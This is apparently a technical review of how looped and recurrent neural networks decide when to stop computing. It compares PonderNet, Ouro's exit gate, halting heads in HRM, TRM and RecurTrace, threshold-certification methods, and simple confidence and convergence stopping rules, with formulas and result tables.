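| Model | Average error | Tasks solved | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal Transformer | 0.29 ± 1.4 | 20 | 10,161 |
| Transformer with PonderNet | 0.15 ± 0.9 | 20 | 1,658 |

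Given the spreads, the difference in error means little. The main result is the sixfold difference in steps, though Banino and colleagues do not specify what the totals count. The Universal Transformer halts separately at each position in the text, while PonderNet halts once for the whole input, so the two totals may not measure quite the same thing.

A third task required combining two memories. The network saw pairs of images, A with B and B with C, and then had to match A to C. PonderNet scored 97.9% and the Universal Transformer 85.6%. On questions about pairs the network had seen, their scores were within a percentage point of each other. Better use of repeated steps would explain this pattern, but the Universal Transformer's scores came from an earlier paper, and the PonderNet model also had an added memory.

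### How Ouro's exit gate learns

Zhu and colleagues used PonderNet's conditional halting probabilities in Ouro. After each loop, the exit gate assigns each token a probability λₜ, and whatever probability remains goes to the last loop. They began pre-training the models with up to eight loops but cut the maximum to four after loss spikes.

In the first stage of training, the gate learns together with the rest of the model. The loss is the expected error in predicting the next token, minus β times the entropy of the distribution over exit depths. Entropy is highest when the probability is spread evenly over the loops. For T loops, the divergence from a uniform prior equals log T minus the entropy, so this is PonderNet's loss with a uniform prior instead of a geometric one. Zhu and colleagues object that a geometric prior confuses learning when to exit with keeping average computation low,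 and that it may leave the deeper loops underexplored. They set β to 0.1 and later halved it, partly to weaken the prior's influence.

The uniform prior makes the gate's output hard to read as a measure of progress, because it favors values that rise with each loop whether or not the model is becoming surer of its answer. To spread its exits evenly over four loops, a gate has to output 1/4 after the first loop, 1/3 after the second and 1/2 after the third. A token whose error never changes would get this rising sequence from the prior alone, however wrong the prediction was.

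In the second stage, Zhu and colleagues hold the language model fixed and train only the gate. For each token they measure how much a loop reduced the error, counting any increase as zero:

Iₜ = max(0, ℓₜ₋₁ − ℓₜ)

They convert this into a target probability of continuing, wₜ = σ(50 · (Iₜ − 0.005)), and use cross-entropy to train the gate's own probability of continuing, 1 − λ, to match it. An improvement of 0.05 gives a target of 0.90, and an improvement of 0.1 gives 0.99. Popescu and colleagues describe this as a marginal-utility signal. It approximates the value of another step more closely than any earlier training signal, but again does not depend on the overall size of the error. A solved token and a hopeless one both have Iₜ = 0, so they get the same target.

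With no improvement, the formula still gives a target of σ(−0.25), or 0.44. The gate therefore never learns to stop with a probability above 0.56, even when a loop is useless or harmful. For a token that gains nothing after its first loop, the cumulative probability of having exited would be 0.56 after one loop, 0.81 after two and 0.92 after three.

Zhu and colleagues are inconsistent about which gate value the target belongs to. Their formula pairs the improvement from loop t with the gate value after loop t, which would train the gate to recognise whether the last loop had helped. Their explanation pairs it with the value after loop t − 1, which would train the gate to predict whether the next loop will help. The explanation better fits both the purpose and the range of the sum, because loops 2 to 4 would then train the three gate values that affect stopping. The printed formula would leave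 the value after loop 1 untrained.

On either reading, the second stage evaluates one loop at a time, while the first compares stopping with all the later loops. Suppose a token has errors of 2, 2, 2 and 0.5 over four loops. A gate that starts from the uniform prior has an expected error of 1.5 if it continues past loop 1, rather than 2 if it stops, so the first stage pushes it to continue. If the second stage's target is read as a prediction, the target for continuing at that point is only 0.44, because the next loop brings no improvement.

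To use the gate, an operator chooses a threshold q, and each token exits at the first loop where its cumulative exit probability reaches q. With PonderNet's example probabilities, the running totals are 0.2, 0.6, 0.92 and 1, so a token exits at loop 2 if q is 0.5 and at loop 3 if q is 0.9. The exit loop is not drawn at random, and the operator can trade accuracy for speed by changing q, without retraining.

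### Ouro's comparison of exit rules

Zhu and colleagues tested the gate on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. They compared a fixed number of loops, a rule that exits when the hidden state has nearly stopped changing, the gate after the first stage, and the gate after both stages. The fixed-depth accuracies match those they report elsewhere for the smaller model, Ouro-1.4B.

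| Rule | Average loops | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 2 | 60.4% |
| Fixed | 3 | 66.7% |
| Fixed | 4 | 67.5% |
| Gate, first stage only | 2.5 | about 64% |
| Gate, both stages | 2.5 | 66% |

The gate with both stages did best at every average depth. It scored 66% with an average of 2.5 loops, nearly as high as the model scored with three fixed loops. The hidden-state rule, which needs no training, came within one or two points of the gate at moderate depths.

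At an average of 2.5 loops, the first-stage gate scores 64%. The fairest comparison is a random choice that stops half the questions at loop 2 and half at loop 3, which would score (60.4 + 66.7)/2, or about 63.6%. The gate is hardly better, so its exits at this depth may depend little on the question, although Zhu and colleagues say that even this gate clearly beats a fixed depth. The second stage adds about two points, and this gain is the evidence that the gate learned something about which inputs would benefit from another loop.

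Threshold experiments by Mishra and colleagues suggest that the gate may have learned little beyond the uniform prior for ordinary tokens. Whether a token exits at loop 2 or loop 3 depends largely on the threshold. At a threshold of 0.3, the Ouro models tuned for written reasoning let nearly all prompt tokens and about 80% of generated tokens exit at loop 2, and none of the models had a noticeable share of exits at loop 1. A gate that had learned only the uniform prior would have running totals of 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, so every token would exit at loop 2 for any threshold above 0.25 and up to 0.5.

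Mishra and colleagues blame the way the first stage applies its prior. Some regularisation is necessary, because without it the gate puts all its probability on the last loop. But Ouro's loss applies the prior to each token separately, which pushes the gate to spread every token's exit probability over all four loops, whether the token is a comma or a digit in a calculation. At β = 0.05, the penalty for putting all of a token's exit probability on one loop is limited to 0.05 × log 4, or about 0.07. Doing so would still lower the total loss if the gate could predict a larger gain than that. For the many tokens whose errors differ by less between loops, the prior is likely to keep the probability spread out.

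To fix this, Mishra and colleagues average the exit distributions of all tokens in a training batch and apply the prior only to the average. Suppose the prior is an even split between two loops, and one token is certain to exit at the first loop and another at the second. Each token's distribution is as far as possible from the prior, but their average matches it exactly and incurs no penalty. In 160-million-parameter models trained from scratch, they report that single tokens then committed to particular depths while the average stayed close to the prior. The change allows the gate to separate tokens by how much they gain from depth. However, the objective still does not reward separating solved tokens from hopeless ones, because raising a token's error equally at every loop does not change how exit distributions rank under the objective.

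### Gates that ration computation across tokens

When the prior applies to a whole batch, tokens in effect compete for the deeper loops. Two other designs make tokens compete directly, and their gates learn from different signals.

*AdaPonderLM* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives each iteration of a looped model its own gate, a small two-layer network with a sigmoid output. Once a token's gate value falls below 0.0001, the token skips all later iterations. The gate value also multiplies the update that the iteration makes to the token, so the ordinary prediction loss can train the gate. If a larger update would improve the prediction, the gradient raises the gate value. If the update makes no difference, the gate receives no gradient, whether the prediction is right or wrong.

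This loss does not favour stopping, so Song and colleagues add a penalty after the first 20,000 training steps. The penalty is the average of the smallest 10% of gate values over all tokens and iterations, so it pushes only the updates that already matter least towards zero. Training tended to collapse into stopping every token or none when the penalty was not limited to the smallest values, or when all iterations shared one gate.

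The savings in computation were modest. A 2.8-billion-parameter model used 3.8 times the computation of an ordinary model, compared with 4 times for its fixed-depth counterpart. It matched the counterpart's perplexity but scored slightly lower on average across other benchmarks (59.6% against 60.4%).

In a 410-million-parameter model, tokens that stopped at step 2 had the lowest average error, about 1.0, and those that stopped at step 4 had the highest, about 2.5. Tokens that stopped at step 1 had a higher error than those that stopped at step 2. If the gate tracked confidence, the most predictable tokens should have stopped first. The gate may instead have tracked the relative benefit of further iterations. In that case, the tokens that stopped at step 1 could include both easy ones and ones too hard for more iterations to help, which would raise the average error. This explanation remains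 a guess, because Song and colleagues, who describe the pattern as a staged filter, did not check whether further iterations would have helped the tokens that stopped first.

They also compared their learned policy with fixed schedules that stopped the same number of tokens overall, and the learned policy had the lowest error. But the fixed schedules still used the gate values to choose which tokens to stop at each step, so the comparison supports only the learned timing of exits. Showing that the gate chose the right tokens would require a control that stops tokens at random.

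*Mixture-of-Recursions* (Bae, Kim and colleagues, 2025) fixes in advance the share of tokens that enter each loop. In the main version, a router scores every token before each loop and admits only those with the highest scores. With three loops, all tokens go through the first, two thirds go through the second and one third go through the third. Whether a token continues depends on the other tokens in the text as well as on its own state, so a token with the same score can continue in one text and stop in another.

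As in *AdaPonderLM*, the score multiplies the block's update, so the language-modelling loss trains it. Picking the top third of a text's tokens requires seeing the whole text, but a model generating text has not yet produced the later tokens. Bae and colleagues therefore add an auxiliary loss that trains the router to predict from the current token alone whether it will be selected. Selected tokens then score close to 1 and the others close to 0, so the score mostly shows which side of the cutoff a token falls on, with little information about degree.

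In their other version, the router uses each token's initial state to assign it one, two or three loops all at once, and a balancing loss keeps the three groups of tokens at similar sizes. This router cannot respond to how the computation is going, because it fixes the exit depth before the later loops run. With three loops and equal training computation, this version averaged 40.0% on a set of benchmarks, compared with 42.6% for the version whose router decides again before each loop. Deciding again may explain the difference, but so may the balancing loss, which lowered accuracy in their tests when it was strong enough to even out the groups.

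Bae and colleagues suggest that tokens more important to the meaning get more loops. They support this with one illustrated sentence, in which words such as "Drugs" get three loops, function words such as "and" get two, and words of middling importance get only one. These counts do not match importance very well, and the router's training gives no reason to expect them to. Training raises a token's score when another update to that token improves the model's predictions, including those for later tokens.

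## Halting heads trained to predict whether the answer is right

The training signals in Adaptive Computation Time, PonderNet and Ouro don't depend on the overall size of the error, so an input the model has solved and one it can't solve push the halting unit in the same direction. A designer can avoid this by giving every step of every training input a yes-or-no label, such as "the answer is right at this step", and training the unit to predict the label. Papers that do this usually call the unit a halting head.

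### How the label determines the estimate

Suppose that a fraction r of the training inputs that produce a given hidden state have the label "yes", and that the head outputs q for that state. The usual loss for yes-or-no labels, binary cross-entropy, then averages

−r log q − (1 − r) log(1 − q)

If q is the head's output and r is the proportion of "yes" labels, the slope of the expected cross-entropy loss in q is (q − r)/(q(1 − q)), which is zero only at q = r. Training therefore moves the output towards r, and the head learns to estimate the probability of whatever the label describes.

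The table shows what a perfect head would do at a given step under three labels, for four kinds of input. The last row assumes that the loss falls only when the answer becomes right.

| Label | Right from now on | Right now, wrong later | Wrong now, right later | Same wrong answer throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The answer is right now | Stop | Stop | Continue | Continue |
| The answer will not change again | Stop | Continue | Continue | Stop |
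| A later step lowers the loss | Stop | Stop | Continue | Stop |

Only the correctness label distinguishes a solved input from a hopeless one, and a head that learns to predict this label estimates confidence. But that head keeps a hopeless input running to the limit. The loss label gives the decision that avoids wasted computation in all four columns, but the output of a head trained on it doesn't indicate whether a finished answer is right.

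The label for whether the model's answer will change comes from *When Does Adaptive Halting Win?* (Pagadala, 2026), which trained a small probe on Ouro to predict it. This label needs no answer key, because it depends only on whether the model's current answer matches its later ones.

### Two values in the Hierarchical Reasoning Model

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, trained HRM, a network with 27 million parameters, to solve puzzles such as hard Sudokus and 30-by-30 mazes. HRM fills in the whole grid at once and then revises it. It has two recurrent modules, one updating less often than the other. This report counts a full round of updates to both, which the paper calls a segment, as one step. After each step, HRM produces a complete answer, and a halting head takes the slower module's state as input.

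The head outputs two numbers between 0 and 1, one for halting and one for continuing. Wang, Li and colleagues train them by Q-learning, a method from reinforcement learning that estimates the reward to expect from each available action. Halting earns a reward of 1 if the whole answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, even by a single cell. Continuing earns nothing immediately, but leads to another choice. The targets after step m are therefore

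halt target = 1 if the answer after step m is right, otherwise 0

continue target = max(Qhalt, Qcontinue) after step m + 1

At the step limit, the continue target is just the next halt value, because the network can't continue further. Suppose the answer after step 1 is wrong, and the head's values after step 2 are 0.7 for halting and 0.6 for continuing. The halt target for step 1 is then 0, and the continue target is 0.7.

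The halt value directly estimates the probability that the current answer is right. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) describes it as approximating the expected quality of the current solution. The continue value estimates the probability of eventually stopping on a right answer. The continue value minus the halt value therefore estimates how much continuing would change the probability of success, with no penalty for extra steps.

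This estimate can reflect outcomes more than one step ahead. If a network works through parity one bit at a time, success at step 40 raises the continue target at step 39, which raises the one at step 38, and so on back to the start. This works only if training sometimes runs long enough to reach the right answer. To make that more likely, Wang, Li and colleagues occasionally set a random minimum number of steps. When they set no minimum, the network halts as soon as the halt value exceeds the continue value.

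Because extra steps carry no penalty, the halt and continue values should both be 1 on a puzzle that the network has solved and will keep solved, and both should be 0 on a puzzle it will never solve. The halt value therefore separates the two cases as clearly as possible, but because it should equal the continue value in each, small errors in the estimates determine when the network stops.

### Halting in training and at test time

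When the model halts on a puzzle during training, a new puzzle takes its place in the batch, which frees computation for other examples. *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) reports that training on Sudoku-Extreme, a set of very hard Sudokus, took fewer than two steps per puzzle on average, out of a maximum of 16.

Wang, Li and colleagues report that at test time, a model with halting nearly matched the accuracy of fixed-depth models while using far fewer steps. But Ge, Liao and Poggio (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, point out that the released code almost always runs the maximum number of steps during evaluation, whatever the head's output. HRM's headline scores therefore don't come from stopping well on the test puzzles. When Ge, Liao and Poggio changed the code to let the head stop the network, they tried thresholds on the halt value alone and on its difference from the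 continue value, but running every step still gave the best accuracy. The two results are compatible, since stopping early can save a lot of computation while losing little accuracy.

The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC-AGI grid puzzles, analysed HRM independently. According to Jolicoeur-Martineau's account of the results, training the model to improve its answer over several steps raised accuracy from 19% to 39%, while the two-module recursion inside each step raised it only from 35.7% to 39.0%. The repetition that the halting head controls was thus the main source of HRM's performance. This doesn't show that the head chose the number of repetitions well. Graves's accuracy results have the same limitation, as the comparison by Fojo and colleagues showed.

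### One correctness output in the Tiny Recursive Model

HRM needs two passes through the model for each training update, because its continue target depends on the values after the next step, and the network must run that step to get them. Jolicoeur-Martineau removed the second pass in the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), which replaces HRM's two modules with a single two-layer network. TRM's head has one output, trained by binary cross-entropy on whether the whole answer is right. During training, the model stops working on a puzzle once this output passes 0.5, but at test time it runs all 16 steps.

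On Sudoku-Extreme, TRM scored 87.4% with the single output and 86.1% with HRM's pair of outputs, a difference that Jolicoeur-Martineau does not consider significant. *Generative Recursive Reasoning* (2026) presents a version of these models that samples its hidden states at random, and also reports comparable performance when halting depends only on the halt value.

The continue value was dispensable, even though distinguishing an unfinished puzzle from a hopeless one requires the difference between the two values. A head that only schedules training examples has little need for this distinction, because the network benefits from practice even on puzzles it can't yet solve, and the step limit prevents any of them from running indefinitely.

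Jolicoeur-Martineau also tried training without early stopping, and performance on new puzzles dropped significantly, probably because the model spent too long on the same examples. The ablations therefore suggest that the head is useful in training, but they don't show how good its decisions would be at test time.

How a halting score can be interpreted depends more on the label used to train the head than on the head's form. *CosmicFish-HRM*, a small language model by Lakkapragada (2026), has a halt score and a continue score, and compares them by almost the same rule as HRM. But it is trained on next-word prediction plus a penalty of 0.01 per step, and neither term gives either score a correctness target. A halt score above the continue score therefore can't be interpreted as it can in HRM.

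### Choosing among answers with the correctness head

*Probabilistic Tiny Recursive Model* (Sghaier, Parviz and Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2026) tested the TRM head on a task it was not built for, choosing among different answers to the same puzzle. The method adds random noise to TRM's hidden state at every step, so that repeated runs can end in different answers, and keeps the answer with the highest halting score. The model needs no retraining.

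A halting head's output may separate right answers from wrong ones only because it tracks how hard the puzzle is. The method largely avoids this problem because all the candidates answer the same puzzle. A head that had learned only which puzzles are hard would choose among them no better than chance.

On a validation set of five puzzle types, with 100 runs per puzzle, choosing an answer at random gave 80.0% accuracy, and choosing the most frequent answer gave 86.2%. Using the halting head's predictions to choose gave 94.6%. At least one run was right on 96.0% of puzzles, so the head achieved 14.6 of the 16 points of improvement possible over random choice. This is good evidence that the head can identify a right answer, even one that appears in only a few runs.

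The result did not carry over to mazes. When any shortest path counted as right, the ordinary model solved 90.8% of the mazes, and at least one noisy run was right for 98.0%. The head's choices were right for only 91.3%, while choosing the most frequent answer did better at 93.2%. Sghaier and colleagues suspect that the head struggles where answers are harder to verify. A Sudoku grid can be checked by looking for repeated digits, but confirming that a maze path is the shortest requires ruling out every shorter one.

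Noise also exposes the head to hidden states unlike those in training. On Sudoku-Extreme, choosing the answer the head scored highest gave 98.5% accuracy at low noise but only 80.0% at the highest level tried. Choosing the most frequent answer stayed within four points of its 98.5% peak, so right answers were still common among the runs, and the head scored some wrong ones higher. Choosing by the highest score is a severe test, because a single badly overrated answer is enough to cause a mistake. The head did better when the puzzles differed from those in training. Sghaier and colleagues trained a model to place queens on a chessboard so that none attacked another, using only puzzles with a single solution, and then tested it on puzzles that mostly had several. On the smaller boards, choosing by the head raised accuracy from 82.4% to 94.9%.

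These experiments measure discrimination rather than calibration. On a sample of validation puzzles, the head's average score before the sigmoid ended near +6 for right answers and near −6 for wrong ones. A score of +6 corresponds to a probability of 0.9975, which is calibrated only if about one in 400 answers with that score is wrong, and the averages can't establish that error rate.

The head may also be overconfident on new puzzles, because cross-entropy trains it towards the success rate on the training puzzles. TRM learned Sudoku-Extreme from only 1,000 puzzles, though in many shuffled versions. If the network solves its training puzzles more often than new ones that produce similar hidden states, the head will overestimate the network's success on the new ones, even when they come from the same collection.

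### RecurTrace's label for continuing

*RecurTrace* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) instead trained a head on the benefit of further computation. It takes a ready-made language model from the Qwen3 family and repeats three of its middle layers. The original weights stay fixed, and each repeated layer gets an added memory of its own states from earlier loops. After each loop, a linear halting head reads the average hidden state over the prompt and outputs a probability of continuing. The depth chosen for the prompt then applies to every word of the answer.

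The label for the head comes from running each training example through 16 loops and recording the loss ℓₜ that the answer would have at every depth:

yₜ = 1 if min(ℓₜ₊₁, …, ℓ₁₆) < ℓₜ − δ, otherwise 0

The margin δ is 0.01. For the earlier token with losses of 2, 2, 2 and 0.5, the label after loop 1 is 1 because loop 4 will lower the loss, whereas Ouro's loss-improvement target would push towards stopping. But the label is only yes or no, so a fall in loss of 0.02 that takes 14 more loops gets the same label as a fall of 1.5 on the next loop.

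The main test used a 1.7-billion-parameter model and 2,400 questions from MathQA, a set of multiple-choice mathematics problems. Wang, Feng and colleagues also trained the same kind of head with a different label, to predict whether the current answer was wrong. The figures are averages over three training runs.

| Rule | Average loops | Right answers out of 2,400 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 1 | 1,199 |
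| Fixed | 2 | 1,313 |
| Fixed | 8 | 1,287 |
| Head trained on "the answer is wrong now" | 2.12 | 1,336 |
| Head trained on "a later loop lowers the loss" | 2.04 | 1,366 |

RecurTrace answered 53 more questions correctly than the best fixed depth, with almost no extra computation. This is a gain of 2.2 percentage points (95% interval 0.8 to 3.6).

Comparing the two heads tests the label more directly, because they had the same capacity and training procedure. Relative to two fixed loops, the head trained on wrong answers used an average of 0.12 extra loops per question and gained 23 right answers, while the head trained on later improvement used 0.04 extra loops and gained 53. Wang, Feng and colleagues explain that the correctness label does not distinguish questions that more depth can help from those that are simply hard. The result covers one dataset and one model size, but it is what we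 would expect from the table of labels.

### The floor on loops

RecurTrace's result depends on a two-loop minimum, which Wang, Feng and colleagues chose on held-out data and the head did not learn. Without this minimum, at the same threshold of 0.5, the head stopped after an average of 1.06 loops. RecurTrace gains 167 right answers over a single loop. The move from one loop to two accounts for 114 of them, and the head accounts for the other 53.

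The threshold may explain part of this collapse. Suppose a second loop fixes 10% of a group of questions and harms none. A well-calibrated head gives these questions a probability of 0.1 and, with a threshold of 0.5, stops on all of them, although continuing would be worthwhile if loops took little compute. But with the threshold lowered to 0.1 and no floor, the model averaged 2.80 loops and answered only 1,287 questions correctly, fewer than with two fixed loops. Wang, Feng and colleagues found that it still stopped too early on some questions and ran too long on others.

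Wang, Feng and colleagues also trained heads with the objectives of Adaptive Computation Time and PonderNet. Both always stopped after one loop, or after two with the floor. The researchers acknowledge that this is a limited test of those methods, because they attached the halting head to a finished model that could no longer adapt to it.

With the floor in place, the RecurTrace head stopped 97.3% of questions at two loops. Of the roughly 65 that went further, 56 changed from wrong to right and 3 from right to wrong. The head clearly gave extra loops to questions that benefited from them, since only 151 of the 1,087 questions answered incorrectly at two loops were answered correctly at any depth up to 16.

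### What RecurTrace's calibration analysis measures

The paper's table on the halting head's calibration reports measures of discrimination instead, comparing the head's output with the label for continuing on held-out questions. The AUROC was modest, at 0.76 after one loop, 0.74 after two and 0.64 after eight. These values don't show how well the head separates right answers from wrong ones, because later loops may not improve a wrong answer.

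The head performs better at the operating point. After two loops, about 153 of the 2,400 test questions would have gained from continuing, as the label defines gain. The head continued 65 questions, and about 55 of them were in this group. Its precision was therefore about 85%, compared with a base rate of 6.4%, but its recall was only 36%.

The two sets of figures are consistent if the held-out and test questions are alike. If the head ranks 36% of the positive cases above almost all negative cases and orders the remaining 64% at random, its AUROC is about 0.36 + 0.64 × 0.5 = 0.68. The measured 0.74 is only slightly higher, and implies an AUROC of about 0.6 on the positive cases that the head missed. On the same assumption about the questions, the head detects a minority of clear cases and ranks the rest only slightly better than chance.

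It is also unclear how well such a head would transfer between tasks. Wang, Feng and colleagues report gains on five other tasks, but they trained a separate head and chose a separate threshold for each.

### Calibrated heads that cannot choose when to stop

Better calibration would not necessarily make a halting head better at deciding when to stop. Pagadala cites Kubaty and colleagues (2026) for the finding that calibration alone is not enough to measure the quality of early-exit classifiers, which are networks that can give an answer at several depths.

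In the earlier example, a network solves 60 of 100 inputs after one step and never solves 10 of the others. Here, we assume that a second step solves the remaining 30 and keeps the first 60 correct. One head outputs 0.6 for every input. Another outputs 0.9 for each input solved after one step and 0.5 for each of the other 40.

| Output after one step | ECE | AUROC for correctness | Inputs solved | Average steps |
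|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 for every input, threshold 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 60 | 1 |
| 0.6 for every input, threshold 0.7 | 0 | 0.5 | 90 | 2 |
| 0.9 if right, 0.5 if wrong, threshold 0.7 | 0.26 | 1 | 90 | 1.4 |

The perfectly calibrated head can't rank the inputs, so any threshold treats them all alike. The other head is underconfident on the solved inputs and overconfident on the rest, with an ECE of 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.26. But its scores separate the solved inputs from those that are still wrong, which saves 0.6 steps per input with no loss of accuracy.

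A head that perfectly separates right answers from wrong ones can still run steps that don't help. This one runs a second step on the 10 inputs that the network still gets wrong afterwards. A head that perfectly predicted whether another step would improve the answer would solve the same 90 inputs in 1.3 steps on average, although its AUROC for correctness would be lower.

### Thresholds with statistical guarantees

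An operator can limit the harm from early stopping even if the head is not calibrated. The usual approach is to leave the head unchanged and choose the threshold on a separate set of calibration questions. CALM (Confident Adaptive Language Modeling), a 2022 method, lets a language model skip its remaining layers on a token. To decide when to skip, it can use the output confidence, the similarity of successive hidden states or the output of a trained classifier. According to Pagadala, CALM sets its thresholds with a procedure called Learn then Test, which treats the choice of a threshold as a series of hypothesis tests.

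Suppose the operator counts an exit as harmful if it gives a wrong answer where the full computation would have given a right one, and wants harmful exits on at most 5% of questions. The operator runs 1,000 calibration questions to full depth and records which ones would have had harmful exits under each candidate threshold. For each threshold, the operator tries to reject the hypothesis that the true rate of harmful exits exceeds 5%. If the true rate were exactly 5%, about 4% of such samples would contain 38 or fewer harmful exits. A threshold tested by itself therefore passes at the 5% significance level if it produces at most 38 harmful exits.

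Testing many thresholds raises the chance that an unsafe one passes by luck. The simplest correction divides the 5% allowance equally among the tests. With 50 thresholds, each has to pass at the 0.1% level, which permits at most 29 harmful exits. The operator then uses the cheapest threshold that passed. For the chosen threshold τ, the guarantee is

P(R(τ) ≤ α) ≥ 1 − δ

where R(τ) is the true rate of harm, α is the permitted rate and δ is the permitted chance of error, both 5% here. The probability refers to the random draw of the calibration questions. *Fast yet Safe* (Jazbec and colleagues, 2024) offers a guarantee of the same form. According to Pagadala, it computes an upper confidence bound on the performance lost relative to the full model and selects a threshold whose bound is acceptable.

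Such a guarantee applies to the average over questions, not to any particular one. It also holds for any signal, however uninformative. If a head output 0.6 for every question, the procedure would reject early stopping wherever stopping on every question did too much harm. A certified threshold is therefore not evidence that the head can assess its own answers.

The guarantee requires future questions to come from the same distribution as the calibration questions. Suppose early exit spoils the answers to 1% of familiar questions and 20% of unfamiliar ones. If 10% of the calibration questions are unfamiliar, the overall rate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 20% = 2.9%, and the threshold passes. If users later ask familiar and unfamiliar questions equally often, the rate rises to 10.5%, even though the network, the head and the rate of harm on each kind of question are unchanged.

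The same thing happens in practice. In *When Does Learning to Stop Help?*, Dong, Qin and Shah (2026) used Learn then Test to decide when models should end their written reasoning. Stopping rules certified on one task exceeded the risk target on another in 18 of 44 pairs of tasks. Pagadala's probe on Ouro, whose thresholds carried no formal guarantee, lost 3.26 points on the unfamiliar benchmark Social IQa, where the allowed loss was one point. Dong and colleagues brought the risk back under control by recalibrating on the new task. Their measure of risk depends on which answers are right, so recalibration requires an answer key for the new questions, which the halting signal cannot supply.

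## Stopping rules that need no halting unit, and how learned gates compare

An engineer can stop a looped model without using a halting unit by setting a threshold on a simple statistic of its predictions or hidden states. Such rules are the natural baseline for a learned gate. If a gate stops no better than a rule based on output probabilities, its success is weak evidence that the model has learned anything about its own progress beyond the information in those probabilities.

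### Convergence rules and confidence rules

Convergence rules stop the loop when further passes barely change anything. This change can be measured as the distance or angle between successive hidden states, the change in the model's scores for the possible answers, or the KL divergence between successive predictions. According to Pagadala, Geiping and colleagues stop their recurrent-depth model on a token once the KL divergence between successive steps falls below 0.0005. He also describes a second-order rule by Pappone and colleagues (2025), which depends on how the size of the steps changes. They report that it beats the KL rule in a small recurrent-depth model.

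Confidence rules stop the loop when the prediction is certain enough. The usual statistics are the top probability, the margin (the gap between the two highest scores) and the entropy:

H(p) = −Σ pₖ log pₖ

Entropy is zero when one option has all the probability and highest when all options are equally likely. The margin here is the difference between the logarithms of the two highest probabilities.

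| Loop | Probabilities of A, B, C | Top probability | Margin | Entropy | KL from previous loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 1.03 | – |
| 2 | 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.70 | 1.25 | 0.80 | 0.0851 |
| 3 | 0.71, 0.195, 0.095 | 0.71 | 1.29 | 0.79 | 0.0003 |

At loop 2, the entropy is −(0.7 log 0.7 + 0.2 log 0.2 + 0.1 log 0.1), or 0.80. The KL divergence from loop 1 is 0.7 log(0.7/0.5) + 0.2 log(0.2/0.3) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.2), or 0.0851. After loop 3, the divergence is below 0.0005, so Geiping and colleagues' threshold would stop the model there, although the model gives A a probability of only 0.71. A rule that requires a top probability of 0.9 would keep the model running.

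When the task is to predict a digit of a random ID, the 0.9 rule never stops, but a convergence rule stops at the second loop, as soon as there are two predictions to compare. A convergence rule therefore comes closer to measuring the value of another step, although it measures what the last step changed rather than what the next one will improve. On bit-by-bit parity, the prediction stays at even odds for 39 steps, so a KL rule would stop at the second step. A rule based on the hidden state might not, because the state has to change as the network works through the bits.

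Convergence rules can also stop later than necessary. In *Prediction Dynamics in Depth-Recurrent Language Models*, Luo and Yu (2026) work out which changes in the scores can alter the winning answer. Suppose A, B and C have scores of 5, 3 and 0. Adding 1 to all three, adding 1 to A alone, or adding 2 to C alone would each be a sizeable change, but A would still win. Luo and Yu compared a criterion based only on how far the scores move relative to one another with the exact condition, that the current answer is already the final one. On 32 questions from each of two benchmarks, the exact condition held earlier in Huginn and Ouro, by an average of 22% to 34% of the full depth. Both criteria need the scores from the last loop, so neither can be used to stop a running model, but the gap shows how late a rule based on the amount of change can stop.

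### Gates against simple rules on modular arithmetic

Popescu and colleagues compared learned gates with both kinds of rule in small models they trained. The task was arithmetic modulo 23, in which only the remainder after division by 23 counts, so 5 × 6 gives 7. Each expression had up to ten operations, and the model had to predict the final result. A block of four layers could run up to six times.

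Some of the models had no gate. Their training loss was a weighted sum of the errors at the six loops, with the same weights for every input:

L = Σ πₜℓₜ

The weights were either equal or geometric. The geometric weights were 30% for the first loop, 21% for the second and so on, with the remainder going to the last. The other models were trained jointly with a gate, which was either a single linear unit or a small two-layer network. They used PonderNet's loss, with the equal or geometric distribution as the prior and β as the prior's weight.

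Popescu and colleagues chose the thresholds on one set of expressions and tested them on another. The table gives the average number of loops each combination needed to reach a given accuracy.

| Training | Stopping rule | 95% | 98% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | Fixed depth | 4.50 | 6.00 | Never |
| Equal weights | Margin | 2.19 | 2.66 | Never |
| With gate, equal prior | Linear gate | 4.49 | 4.49 | Never |
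| With gate, equal prior | Two-layer gate | 4.30 | Never | Never |
| Geometric weights | Fixed depth | 2.50 | 3.50 | 3.50 |
| Geometric weights | Margin | 1.38 | 1.50 | 1.55 |
| With gate, geometric prior | Linear gate | 2.80 | Never | Never |
| With gate, geometric prior | Two-layer gate | 3.58 | Never | Never |

With geometric weights, the margin rule reached 99% accuracy at about 1.5 loops, and rules based on entropy and top probability did equally well. The learned gates never reached 99%. The comparison even favoured the gates, because Popescu and colleagues picked the best β for each kind of gate but used only the margin rule for the models without a gate.

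The figures may still make the simple rules look better than they are. The table reports averages over three training runs, but a fixed depth is a whole number, and three whole numbers cannot average 2.50. The average probably covers only two runs, which would mean the third never reached 95% at any depth. If so, the 1.5-loop figure comes only from the runs that reached 95%.

Convergence rules did worse than confidence rules on this task. In one of the models with geometric weights, stopping on top probability kept accuracy at 100% with 1.26 loops, while the KL rule took 2.32 loops for nearly the same accuracy. Part of that difference arises because a KL rule cannot stop at the first loop. A rule based on the movement of the hidden state used 5.80 of the six loops.

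### Why the models trained with gates did worse

Popescu and colleagues blame the same feedback that was described for PonderNet: a loop where the gate seldom stops gets little training, so its answers stay poor. For example, if the gate gives the first loop a stopping probability of 0.02 on an expression, the first answer gets 2% of the training weight, compared with 30% under the fixed geometric weights.

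Raising β does not solve the problem. A very large β forces the gate's probabilities to match the prior on every input. The loss weights then equal the fixed ones, but the gate no longer distinguishes between inputs. A small β lets the gate respond to the input, but also lets it leave some loops with too little training.

One model trained with a gate scored 75.4% when the gate stopped it after 1.59 loops on average, and only 76.1% when it was forced to run all six. A model trained with fixed geometric weights scored 100% after six loops. Stopping early lowered the gated model's accuracy by less than one point, so most of its deficit came from the answers its loops produced. This was a single model, and other linear gates with the same prior reached 95%.

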